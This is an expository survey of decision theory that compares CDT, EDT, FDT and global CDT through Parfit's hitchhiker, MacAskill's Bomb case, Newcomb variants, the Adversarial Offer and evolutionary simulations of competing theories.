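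Parfit argues against (A) with a story about two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other, who makes himself ignore all threats because this is the only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On (A), it is rational to refuse and die. Gauthier once accepted this, but later moved to (B), which seems to avoid this result because the disposition has turned out badly. Parfit then changes the story so that the disposition once saved the second man's life, and a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. On (B), it is now rational for him to refuse. (C) gives the sensible answer, but it also permits people to break any promise they can break secretly and profitably, which Gauthier wanted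 to show is irrational.

Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* revises Gauthier's view. It evaluates dispositions from a "critical point", and readers disagree about whether that point can be early enough to deal with a predictor who made his forecast before the agent was born. Fisher accepts that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT, but he argues that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. Fixing a critical point produces definite answers, but someone who has already arrived in town may still ask why an earlier time should govern what she does now.

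### Acts as side effects

Parfit thinks that no choice of time would save the principle. In a case he takes from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees this and realises that threats are now useless, so he will soon leave. Until then, the man, in his insanity, burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Insanity is the best disposition for him to have at that moment, so even (C) counts burning the manuscripts as rational. Yet the burning does no good, since the robber was already convinced. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that such an act is rational.

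Parfit also uses this distinction in a dispute over deterrence. David Lewis had argued that it can be rational to intend to retaliate even though retaliating would be irrational. Gauthier replied that anyone who accepts a policy must accept the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the intention or disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. Similarly, the hitchhiker gets her ride because of the disposition the driver sees in her face, and the payment is a cost that comes with that disposition.

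*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* also defends judging dispositions and acts separately, and criticises both Gauthier and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had argued that someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has no need to envy the person who took one, since she could have made the same choice. A defender of separate verdicts thinks she should envy the other person's disposition, because copying the choice after the forecast would only have cost her $1,000. The luckiest person would be someone with a settled disposition to take one box who took both in a lapse that no predictor could foresee, and left with $1,001,000. If "disposition" instead covers everything that determines the act, including the tendency to lapse, the disposition and the act cannot differ in this way.

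Gauthier defended his view early on by arguing that the ordinary self-interest theory recommends believing it, because people who believe it do better. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's conflicting theory is false, and if the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends. Parfit adds that being useful does not make a belief true. Gauthier himself imagines a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality.

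*Assure and Threaten* contains a better argument. Gauthier denies that acts have a standard of their own in the way that beliefs have truth. On his view, which acts are rational depends on which ways of deliberating serve the agent's aim. If so, his claim is about what makes an act rational, and he does not have to infer truth from usefulness. Parfit's man with the manuscripts is still a problem for principles that mention only dispositions, but he is less clearly a problem for a principle about deliberation, since the drug does not give him a better way of deliberating.

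### Changing what the agent wants

The conflict disappears if the agent's preferences change. MacIntosh thinks deterrence cases show that keeping one's present preferences can be irrational. On his view, an agent should acquire different preferences if having them would better satisfy her present ones, and acting on the new preferences will then maximise expected utility in the ordinary way. Schwarz similarly would design a successful agent to follow CDT but care about what happens to others. An agent with a vengeful streak would also seldom face blackmail.

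If the hitchhiker values keeping her word at more than $1,000, CDT recommends paying in town, and the driver can expect her to do so. This may well explain why trustworthy people do not find the case puzzling. But valuing one's word does not help an agent who cares only about her life and money, unless she can change what she cares about before the driver looks at her.

### Spohn's early decision

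In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Wolfgang Spohn (2012) concludes that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem and can do so without changing their criterion for acts. He had favoured taking both boxes since 1976, but came to think that the usual graph of the problem leaves out the agent's decision, which he distinguishes from her act. He uses "decision" to mean the whole state of mind that causes the act, including beliefs, desires and an intention.

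In Spohn's graph, arrows run from the decision to both the act and the forecast. All the arrows represent ordinary causation, so deciding on one box makes the predictor likely to fill the opaque box, and CDT recommends one-boxing. If one then removes the decision, Spohn's rules leave an arrow from the act to the forecast. This arrow runs backwards in time, but it represents only that the two have a common cause.

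Ellery Eells had also added the decision to the graph, but he made an earlier, unknown factor the common cause of the decision and the forecast. As in his tickle defence, the agent's act then gives her no further evidence about the forecast, and she should take both boxes. The dispute is therefore about whether the decision comes early enough to influence the predictor. In the toxin puzzle it clearly can, because the scholar asks for an intention by midnight. In Newcomb's problem, the agent usually hears about the boxes only after the predictor has left.

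Spohn replies that the agent may have been committed to taking one box all along, and discovers this when she deliberates. He compares this to believing that there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. It is easy to accept that people have commitments they haven't noticed, but when the agent hears about the boxes, she can no longer choose a commitment that predates the forecast. The reply *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* also arrives at taking one box, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

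A defender of global CDT can accept Spohn's argument as an evaluation of early decisions, but disagrees with him about what the agent should do in front of the boxes. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so the agent has nothing left to choose. If she does reconsider, she was not fully decided, and global CDT recommends taking both boxes. Likewise, if a hitchhiker decided in the desert to pay but finds in town that she can change her mind, she was not fully decided, and global CDT recommends not paying.

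### Whether a split verdict gives guidance

A hitchhiker who accepts global CDT arrives in town believing that it was best to be disposed to pay but that it would be irrational to pay. A defender can argue that this doesn't leave her without guidance, because the two verdicts concern different questions. In the desert, she may be able to affect what sort of person the driver sees, while in town she can affect only whether she hands over $1,000. At each point, the theory ranks the options she still has and gives one answer. MacAskill therefore rejects the phrase "rational irrationality", because the act is irrational and the disposition that leads to it is rational, so no single thing is both.

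The agent still cannot comply with both verdicts. If she gives herself a lasting disposition to pay, she will later act irrationally. If she acts rationally in town, she must have failed to acquire the disposition, and that failure was irrational if she could have acquired it. Parfit accepts this about the self-interest theory and says that people must then do the best they can, which is to acquire the disposition. So the theory gives her definite advice in the desert. He also denies that paying becomes rational if her disposition is too strong to resist. Its strength may protect her from some kinds of criticism, but it does not give her a reason to pay.

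She may find that advice hard to follow. Gauthier argues that a person cannot sincerely assure someone that she will do what she believes she will have sufficient reason not to do. If he is right, a believer in global CDT cannot simply decide in the desert to pay. She needs an indirect method, such as hypnosis or a drug. With the numbers above, the method would be worth using if it cost less than $979,010, but an agent who accepted Gauthier's theory could simply decide to pay and would not have to buy one. Parfit replies that people can sometimes become disposed to act in ways they consider irrational, as the man with the safe did. He adds that it may be just as hard to make oneself believe Gauthier's theory if the only reason to believe it is that the belief would be useful.

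The objector may want a single verdict on the whole course of action, from the desert to the town. Global CDT can supply one, since a course of action is also a focal point. In the desert, committing to pay and then paying is worth $989,010, and making no commitment is worth $10,000. Committing and then refusing would be worth more than either, but Gauthier points out that nobody can choose to give a sincere assurance while also choosing to break it. He takes this as a reason to pay on arrival, because paying is part of the best course she could have chosen. On global CDT, however, the ranking of courses in the desert has no bearing on the choice in town, where she has already had the ride and can keep the $1,000 by refusing to pay.

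## The Bomb case and the standards for judging a decision theory

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which an agent who follows FDT gives up her life, rather than the $1,000 that a hitchhiker gives up by paying the driver once she is in town. He presented the case as a counterexample to FDT. The theory's defenders replied that he was applying the wrong test, and the debate shifted to how to compare decision theories.

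### A bomb that the agent can see

An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. She can see a bomb in Left, and if she takes that box, the bomb will go off and she will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her to find out which box she would take. He put a bomb in Left if he predicted she would take Right, and put nothing in either box if he predicted she would take Left. He made only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. His note says that he predicted she would take Right, so he put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, she has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

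CDT recommends Right because the bomb is there whatever she does, and EDT recommends Right because she already knows that it is there. FDT recommends Left. Under FDT, she supposes that her function returns "Left" for this input, in which case the simulation would also have returned "Left", the predictor would not have placed the bomb, and she would have saved $100.

From before the forecast, this looks like a good policy. Let *L* be the loss from burning to death, in dollars, and suppose that the simulated agent also sees a bomb. The expected costs of the two ways of responding to a bomb are:

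Left: 10⁻²⁴ × *L*

Right: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100, which is almost exactly $100

Left is the better policy until *L* reaches about $10²⁶, roughly what the world economy would produce in a trillion years at its present size. If the agent values her life at $1,000,000, as Arbital's hitchhiker does, the Left policy has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁸. Someone who refused to accept any risk of death to save $100 would still prefer Right, but people accept some risk of death to save much less, for example when they cross busy roads.

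FDT's recommendation depends on the predictor's accuracy. With *L* at $1,000,000, Left is the better policy only if the predictor errs less than about once in 10,000 forecasts, so FDT recommends Right when he is only 99% accurate.

### The argument from Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill's argument has three premises:

1. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield, she should choose the act that yields the most utility. He calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs.
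2. In Bomb, the agent is certain of both. Left would kill her and Right would cost her $100.
3. FDT recommends Left.

The first two premises imply that she should take Right, and the third then implies that FDT is mistaken. MacAskill thinks that every plausible decision theory should satisfy the first premise. Expected utility is a method for handling uncertainty, and an agent without uncertainty can just compare the outcomes. He also considers FDT's recommendation to take Left much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

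One could object to the second premise on the grounds that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty. The Bomb case supports his second point, because with *L* at $1,000,000, Right is better by the agent's present probabilities as long as she thinks the chance that the bomb is real is above 1 in 10,000.

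A commenter on the essay agrees that she should take Right, because she is probably misinformed about the predictor. If the description of him is accurate, an agent who takes Left on seeing a bomb will see one only once in 10²⁴ times, so seeing one is strong evidence that the description is wrong. This possibility also affects the choice of policy. Suppose she thought from the start that there was a one in a million chance that the predictor was a fraud who places bombs by tossing a coin. The Left policy then costs about 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ × *L*, while Right still costs about $100. Left is now better only if *L* is below about $200 million, so an agent who values her life at more than that should take Right under FDT as well. The $10²⁶ threshold holds only if she trusted the description almost completely before she saw anything.

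### What the simulated agent sees

The third premise depends on what the simulated agent sees, which MacAskill does not specify. In the discussion below the essay, Dai points out that the agent might see either a bomb in Left or an empty box.

If she sees an empty box, she takes Left, since it is free and harmless. A real agent who sees a bomb can then infer that the predictor made one of his rare mistakes. The forecast depended on how she would respond to an empty box, so her response to the bomb did not affect it. Updateless decision theory therefore recommends Right, and the case is no longer a counterexample.

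If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, the real agent cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. Dai considers a selfish agent, who cares only about what happens to *her* and not to any copy. She reasons that if she is in the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her. If she is real, Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right. An updateless agent cannot have such values, because her utilities attach to whole histories of the world, which don't specify which person in them is her. In effect, she has to care about her copies. Dai thinks that people plausibly do have selfish values, and that Bomb is a real problem for updateless theories as advice to them. It is less of a problem for designing artificial agents, since there seems to be no reason to make them selfish.

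Another commenter replied that even a selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to take Left. Dai agreed but pointed out that she can answer, "no binding commitment was in fact made". He said he did not know what to say to her unless someone could show that her values were wrong.

An agent who does care about the real person can reason causally, as in Neal's argument about conscious simulations, but the answer then depends on what she expects to do. If she is the simulation, taking Left causes the predictor to leave out the bomb and saves the real agent $100. If she expects to take Right, then the simulation and the real agent both see a bomb, and she thinks she is equally likely to be either. Left then gives her an even chance of saving the real agent $100 and an even chance of dying, so Right is clearly better. If she expects to take Left, then the real agent almost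 never sees a bomb, so whoever sees one is almost certainly the simulation, and Left is better for any *L* below about $10²⁶. Each expectation therefore favors the act she expects to take, and CDT gives no reason to start with one instead of the other.

### Judging by the prior

Demski accepts that the simulated agent sees a bomb, and he defends taking Left. In his view, a theory does well if it selects the policy with the highest expected utility under the problem's prior, which is the set of probabilities from before the agent observes anything. The description of Bomb includes such a prior because it gives the predictor's error rate. Under that prior, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who follows FDT does better than one who follows CDT or EDT. Demski compares MacAskill to a gambler who accepted a bet at those odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational.

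Demski also proposes that whoever states a decision problem should be able to say how one could reliably put agents into it. He calls this the problem's construction and judges agents by how well they deal with the construction as a whole. A construction for Bomb has to include all the agents who never see a bomb because they would have taken Left. If the problem included only a visible bomb and a $100 fee, without a predictor, FDT would recommend Right. CDT and EDT, unlike FDT, treat the versions with and without a predictor as the same problem. Demski adds that a version of FDT could accept Guaranteed Payoffs for an agent who had no uncertainty even in her prior.

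MacAskill objected to an earlier version of this standard with an example about sandwiches. Someone's prior is that she prefers avocado to hummus, but she then tastes both and discovers that she prefers hummus. He argues that if her choice is judged by her prior, she should still choose avocado, which is absurd.

The objection fails because the standard applies to policies. Suppose she was initially 70% sure she would prefer avocado, and the sandwich she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 6. By her prior, always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, while tasting both and then choosing the one she prefers has an expected value of 10. In most problems, the best policy uses the evidence in this way. Bomb is different only because the agent's response to the evidence affects whether she receives it.

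The gambling analogy is weaker because a gambler who has lost cannot take back his stake, whereas the agent in front of the boxes can still take Right and live. She knows she is not in any of the worlds where her policy saved someone $100. MacAskill asks why she should care how well she would have done in worlds she knows are not actual. Demski answers that agents who would take back the stake are not offered the bet. That is a good reason to want to be an agent who takes Left, but it does not show what someone who already faces the bomb gains by taking Left.

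Optimality by the prior therefore cannot serve as a neutral test. It ranks policies by the quantity that updateless theories require agents to maximise, so it favours those theories. Guaranteed Payoffs isn't neutral either, because it ranks acts by what the agent knows when she chooses, which favours CDT and EDT.

### Drivers and ransoms

Guaranteed Payoffs forbids Parfit's hitchhiker to pay once she is safely in town, and it forbids leaving the $1,000 behind in transparent Newcomb. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay therefore cannot use the principle against FDT, though a defender of global CDT can, because she already believes that paying is irrational.

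One could, however, hold that the hitchhiker should pay but the agent in Bomb should take Right. The hitchhiker pays in the same world in which her disposition saved her life, whereas the agent in Bomb has gained nothing from her disposition in the world she is in. Applying Gauthier's test for when to keep a commitment leads to the same two conclusions. Anyone who holds this intermediate view needs a principle weaker than Guaranteed Payoffs and must also reject optimality by the prior.

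Critics of FDT also offer a variant in which the loss is not rare. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes a person only if he expects her to cut off her own leg thirty years later, for no benefit. Under FDT, she should cut it off, provided that being awake is worth enough to her. The critics reply that she has already been awake for thirty years and nothing she does now can change that. The case has the same structure as the Hitchhiker, but with a longer delay and a gruesome injury in place of a cash payment. A defender of FDT has to decide whether these differences matter or only make the correct answer harder to accept.

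A comparison from July 2026 recasts Bomb as a ransom demand. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data. If he does, the company can pay $100 to recover it or refuse and suffer a large loss. A refusal also hurts the extortionist, who has wasted his effort and attracted the police. He therefore predicts the company's response and attacks only if he expects it to pay. Paying corresponds to taking Right, and refusing corresponds to taking Left. The extortionist almost never attacks a company that is known to refuse. Once in a trillion trillion times, he misjudges such a company and it loses its data. Few people would call the policy of refusing irrational because of that one loss.

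The only addition to Bomb is the extortionist's cost, which gives him a motive. But the comparison also brings in considerations that MacAskill deliberately excluded. Real companies refuse ransoms partly because other criminals are watching and will remember. In Bomb, the predictor is dead, no other agents exist, and no one will predict the agent again. If the company's data were already encrypted and there were nobody left to deter, it would be much less obvious that the company should refuse.

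### Six meanings of "more utility"

Yudkowsky and Soares place most weight on the argument that agents who follow FDT get more utility. They suggest that supporters of all three theories would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to hide the correct theory of rationality from her for her own good. Schwarz describes the opposite view, that it would be better to be irrational in some situations, as standard in the field.

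MacAskill agrees that utility is what matters but finds that the FDT paper uses the phrase in several senses. The table lists each sense and its main difficulty.

| Which agents do better | What this ranks | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Those who get more over their lives by following the theory | Decision procedures | CDT and EDT are criteria for acts |
| Those who get more on average when they face one problem repeatedly | Decision procedures | The same as above |
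| Those who get more "in expectation" | Unclear | The time and the kind of expectation are missing |
| Those who tend to get more in practice | Decision procedures | The answer depends on what the world is like |
| Those who get more in fair problems | Behaviour in one class of problems | The class has no definition |
| Those who do well across possible worlds, including worlds they are not in | Policies | CDT and EDT can also do well, given the right choice of worlds |

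The first meaning is the most common in the paper. On that reading, FDT is an indirect theory of acts and not a true rival to CDT.

MacAskill also doubts that FDT would come out best in a comparison of decision procedures. Which theory a parent should hope a daughter follows depends on the facts. He would hope that she follows EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, but CDT if he knew that she did not have it. If she is going to face long-dead predictors and he doesn't know what is in their boxes, EDT or FDT would be best, but if he knows and she does not, he would prefer CDT. In a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory. The gene example is odd by his own standards, because following EDT would not change her genes, and hoping that she abstains from smoking is hoping for good news about her health.

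Each theory is best by its own standard, but Demski replies that only FDT, of the three, is self-endorsing. Son-of-CDT, the theory a CDT agent would choose to replace CDT with, is not quite FDT, so this reply counts against CDT more clearly than it counts for FDT.

Demski also uses MacAskill's own proposal against him. If global CDT can evaluate anything, it can evaluate the output of an algorithm for a given input. In Bomb, changing that output also changes what the predictor's simulation does, so "Left" is the best output for the algorithm to give. MacAskill could accept this and still say that the act of taking Left is wrong. Demski does not think such distinctions answer the argument for FDT, because he believes the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should in turn prescribe the best acts.

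### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim for FDT to fair problems. As an example of an unfair one, they imagine a rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Following the rule usually leads to bad choices, but its followers get rich if a predictor rewards exactly those who use it. Causal decision theorists say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards one-boxers in the same arbitrary way.

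Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the first predictor rewards people for how they reach a decision, which they may not control, while the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to the decision itself. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, whatever their reasons.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, an essay that defends comparing theories only on fair problems, sets out more explicit conditions. The agent makes decisions, and predictors can simulate her perfectly. She knows in advance how the situation works, including which simulations of her might exist. The predictors can observe only what she would do, not which theory she follows. The essay then explains what happens when the last two conditions don't hold.

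In Newcomb's Revenge, a predictor gives the agent $1,000,000 if she would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. He finds out by running a simulation of her that believes it faces the ordinary problem. In Newcomb's Apology, he instead rewards agents who would take only one box in the ordinary problem. In both problems, the agent can also take $1,000 without affecting the larger prize. The table also includes two unfair problems in which a predictor rewards agents for following a particular theory.

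| Problem | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Reward for following CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Reward for following FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If Revenge and Apology have equal weight, and so do the two rewards, these four problems cancel out. FDT's overall advantage is then $999,000 times the weight of Newcomb's problem. A reversed version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor fills the box only for agents he expects to take both, doesn't cancel this advantage. An FDT agent who knows that rule takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, the same as a CDT agent.

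The argument relies on the equal weights, which no one has to accept. Someone who expected to meet more predictors like the one in Revenge would have a reason to prefer CDT. A commenter also disputes that Newcomb's problem is fair. If the most useful option is the one that causes the best result, the predictor is punishing people for choosing it, and so punishing followers of CDT in particular. MacAskill makes the related complaint that saying FDT does better in Newcomb's problem assumes the point in dispute, since a causal decision theorist believes that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility.

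Another difficulty came up in discussion of the essay. Suppose an agent faces a small Newcomb problem with prizes of $1 and $1,000, but might be a simulation inside a large version of Revenge with prizes of $1 million and $1 billion. If she cares equally about both situations and thinks them about equally likely, she should take both boxes, because the possible gain of $1 billion outweighs the possible loss of $1,000. FDT's answer to the small problem therefore depends on which other problems she might be in. The essay's author accepts this and concludes that one has to fix a set of problems and their weights before comparing theories. That amounts to choosing a prior, so restricting the comparison to fair problems does not avoid the dispute over whether to judge theories by the prior.

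Demski's proposal is more exact. He would define the problems as single-player games in which payoffs depend only on the player's moves and chance. Such a game cannot include a rule that rewards someone for following a particular theory. The best strategy for the game as a whole is the updateless one. CDT's recommendation corresponds to a further requirement, that the strategy also be best from every point the player might reach. The definition covers Bomb and transparent Newcomb, but it excludes problems with several players and problems in which the agent is uncertain about mathematics, which include many of the cases that motivated FDT. It also ranks whole strategies, so a causal decision theorist would see it as another way of asking which policy is best.

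### A bet that loses money

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for situations in which an agent loses money by making a purchase she could have declined. It is harder for her to blame someone else for this loss than in Newcomb's problem, where a causal decision theorist who gets only $1,000 can blame the predictor for leaving the opaque box empty.

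In their Adversarial Offer, a buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1 or buy nothing. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. She is right 75% of the time, and both of them know it. A box that the buyer takes therefore has a 25% chance of containing the money:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT agent buys nothing, and so does an FDT agent if the forecast depends on her function. The calculation is different for a CDT agent, who holds the forecast fixed. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be her probabilities that the seller forecast no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. For that box, she expects at least:

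0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

She buys it. As soon as she has paid, she realises that her box is probably empty and regrets the purchase.

The seller can make a profit even if she is right only 55% of the time, by putting between $2 and about $2.22 in the boxes instead of $3. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people, which suggests that many people are predictable enough for the seller to profit.

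They also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to avoid the offer. The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday he expects that purchase to lose him $0.25, as an outsider would, so CDT recommends paying the $0.20. He ends up with a sure loss, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

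A coin whose outcome the seller cannot predict would protect some buyers. It would not help a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically, because CDT never strictly favours tossing the coin. The seller can also deter buyers from tossing it by watching for the toss and emptying both boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so CDT recommends choosing a box directly, and the original problem returns.

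In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz answers that the argument applies only to a version of CDT that uses the probabilities an agent has before she deliberates. He thinks a choice must maximise expected utility at the moment of choosing. If the buyer settles on the first box, she becomes confident that it is empty and that the second is full, so she cannot rationally take the first. The same is true of the second box. She cannot settle on buying nothing either, since she would then expect both boxes to be full. She should therefore remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how her indecision will end, the box she takes has an even chance of containing the $3. Her average profit is then $0.50, so she has no reason to pay on Monday and does better than an EDT agent.

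But if the seller can foresee how the buyer's hesitation will end, no choice is stable. In that case, Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is better than buying a box, though he could also understand someone who said there is no rational advice to give. Oesterheld and Conitzer want a theory that gives advice here, because some agents are predictable. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can foresee everything the program does, including how it stops hesitating.

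Policy-CDT avoids the sure loss. On Monday, refusing both offers is a better policy than paying, and the agent sticks to it on Tuesday. But she still buys a box in the single offer if the forecast was made before she adopted her policy. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that policy-CDT's recommendations can depend on trivial details. Suppose an agent should follow the policy she would have chosen before her first decision, and a predictor studies her on Friday for a Newcomb problem on Saturday. Having to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint can change what she should do on Saturday, because it means her policy is chosen before the predictor studies her. Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about a CDT agent who uses several sets of probabilities at once and judges each option by the least favourable set. She declines the boxes offered for sale and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's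 problem.

This standard ranks acts and sequences of acts. The expected loss of $0.25 is what an observer would predict given that the buyer takes a box. The calculation is the same in EDT, so the single offer favours EDT and other theories that take one box in Newcomb's problem. The Monday version is a stronger argument because losing $0.20 for certain is a loss on any theory. But EDT has a similar weakness. In Arntzenius's baseball bets, an agent who follows EDT steadily loses money on wagers she was free to choose differently.

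FDT fails at least one test of this kind. An agent who sees the bomb and takes Left, as FDT recommends, also suffers a loss she could have avoided for $100. But no one could regularly profit from exploiting her, because the bomb appears only once in a trillion trillion attempts.

### Letting the theories compete

Another way to compare decision theories is to see which agents prosper. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) ran computer simulations in which agents with different theories play a game. In each generation, 1% of the population reproduces, with high scorers more likely to do so. Another 1% dies, with low scorers more at risk, and 0.1% changes type at random.

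The main game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 7 each, mutual defection pays 4 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets 1. Topper started with 10,000 agents, divided equally between CDT agents, who always defect, agents who always cooperate, and FDT agents. Before each game, every agent receives a signal about the other's type that is right 90% of the time. An FDT agent cooperates if the signal indicates another FDT agent and otherwise defects. The average payoffs in the first generation are:

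FDT: 6.8

CDT: 6.1

Always cooperate: 3.1

FDT agents came to dominate the population. When Topper weakened the signal to 60% accuracy or below, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. At about 65% accuracy, FDT agents began to outcompete CDT agents. They also took over when they started as a small minority, as long as random changes of type continued. Without those changes, a population that began with about nine CDT agents for every FDT agent kept that ratio.

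In transparent Newcomb, with prizes of $1,000 and $10,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent gets $9,910 on average and a CDT agent $1,100. FDT spread so quickly that it won even when the population started with no FDT agents. Topper then drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random. FDT quickly dominated in three of the first six runs, with predictor accuracy as low as 68.9%. When the predictor is too unreliable for the prizes drawn, both theories recommend taking both boxes, so neither has an advantage.

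In the third game, each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. In a population divided equally between FDT agents, CDT agents and random guessers, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average, and CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. This result is less informative because Topper programmed the CDT agents to ignore one another when estimating the average. He acknowledges that this makes them rather shallow. Nothing in CDT prevents an agent from estimating how other CDT agents will guess.

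The simulations show that FDT agents can thrive when others can partly see what they are like. They do not show that cooperating is the rational act, because selection operates on an agent's type, which determines both how it acts and what signal it sends. The standard therefore ranks dispositions and favours whichever attracts good treatment. A supporter of global CDT could have predicted the results. The design also leaves out agents that send the FDT signal and then defect. Such agents would do better than followers of either theory until the others learned to recognise them.

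In an evolutionary version of Bomb, agents who take Left would almost certainly spread. With 10,000 agents playing 100 rounds in each of 750 generations, the expected number of deaths from the bomb would be less than one trillionth. Agents who take Right would pay $100 nearly every time. Those who object to taking Left would expect this result, but their objection concerns the one agent who does see the bomb.

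### Imposing a theory on a population

Sjölander (2026) complains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that philosophers often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes measuring it from the viewpoint of a policy-maker who can influence how people decide, for example through education. For each theory *d*, the policy-maker asks what the average utility would be if she made everyone follow *d*, which Sjölander writes as E(U(*d*)).

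He calculates it with a causal model in which a person's decision theory is itself a variable. The theory and the person's beliefs determine the act, and the act helps determine the utility. He assumes that people have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. Under these assumptions, he proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT, and that a third theory, which he calls personal decision theory, does at least as well as any other. Personal decision theory tells each agent to maximise her own utility under each act, whereas he defines CDT as maximising the average for the population she belongs to. If 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off abstaining, CDT in his sense has everyone smoke, while personal decision theory has each person do whichever is better for her. Many causal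 decision theorists would say that their theory already uses whatever an agent knows about herself.

Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because a person's theory can affect the forecast as well as her act. Let *x* be the small prize, *z* the large one, and Δ the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts both boxes. CDT then does better than EDT if and only if:

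Δ < *x*/*z*

With the usual prizes, the threshold is 0.001. If imposing a theory has no effect on the forecasts, people who follow CDT get $1,000 more than people who follow EDT. If imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-box forecast from 0.01 to 0.99, people who follow CDT average $11,000 and people who follow EDT average $990,000. Sjölander does not analyse FDT separately, but he assumes that the forecast depends only on which act a theory prescribes for everyone. People who follow any theory that always prescribes taking one box, as FDT does in this problem, therefore get the same result as people who follow EDT.

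The measure treats decision theories as dispositions and ranks them by the causal effects of giving them to people, which is in effect global CDT's formula. It favours no theory in advance, but it does assume that they should be compared causally. The result also depends on when the policy-maker intervenes. In Bomb, if she makes everyone follow FDT before the predictor runs his simulations, each person faces an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × *L*, compared with $100 under CDT. If she waits until the predictor is dead, the bombs are already in place, and everyone who sees one and follows FDT burns to death.

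## Whether the approaches differ in substance

Two people who disagree about whether the hitchhiker's payment is "rational" may agree about everything else, because one is judging her act and the other her disposition. Two theories differ in substance, rather than only in what they evaluate, if their verdicts on the same object differ given the same fully described case and the same beliefs and values. The object must be specified with a time, since a disposition that begins in the desert has different effects from one that begins in town.

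By this test, FDT and global CDT disagree about the hitchhiker in town, since FDT recommends paying and global CDT recommends keeping the $1,000. But a defender of FDT can reply that the theory, as *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents it, ranks outputs of a decision function rather than physical acts. If so, the two verdicts concern different objects and may both be right.

### The case for equivalence

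Demski uses this idea to argue that MacAskill had already accepted most of FDT. If the focal point is the algorithm's output, FDT is global CDT, and this is how Demski arrived at "Left" in Bomb. In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he adds that "Left" is also best under a global version of EDT, because it is the best news about how the algorithm does in such problems. He says the global CDT argument for "Left" works only if intervening on the output also affects a predictor who runs the same algorithm.

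A commenter on the same essay gives another argument for equivalence, in which someone builds an agent for a problem she knows it will face. Building it to take one box causes it to do so, and also causes a predictor who later simulates it to fill the box. On this reading, if CDT recommends building a certain agent, the right act under FDT is whatever that agent would do. Some defenders of FDT go further and say that decision theory is about which source code to run, so FDT is just CDT applied to that choice.

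Both arguments assume that a change in the agent's output would also change the predictor's copy. Whether it would depends on what "the output" means:

- It could be the physical event in the agent's brain or processor when she chooses. This event comes after the forecast and has no effect on it, so global CDT ranks outputs exactly as it ranks acts.
- It could be a feature of her program that has been there since someone wrote it. If the predictor copied the program later, a different program would have caused a different forecast, and global CDT agrees with FDT.
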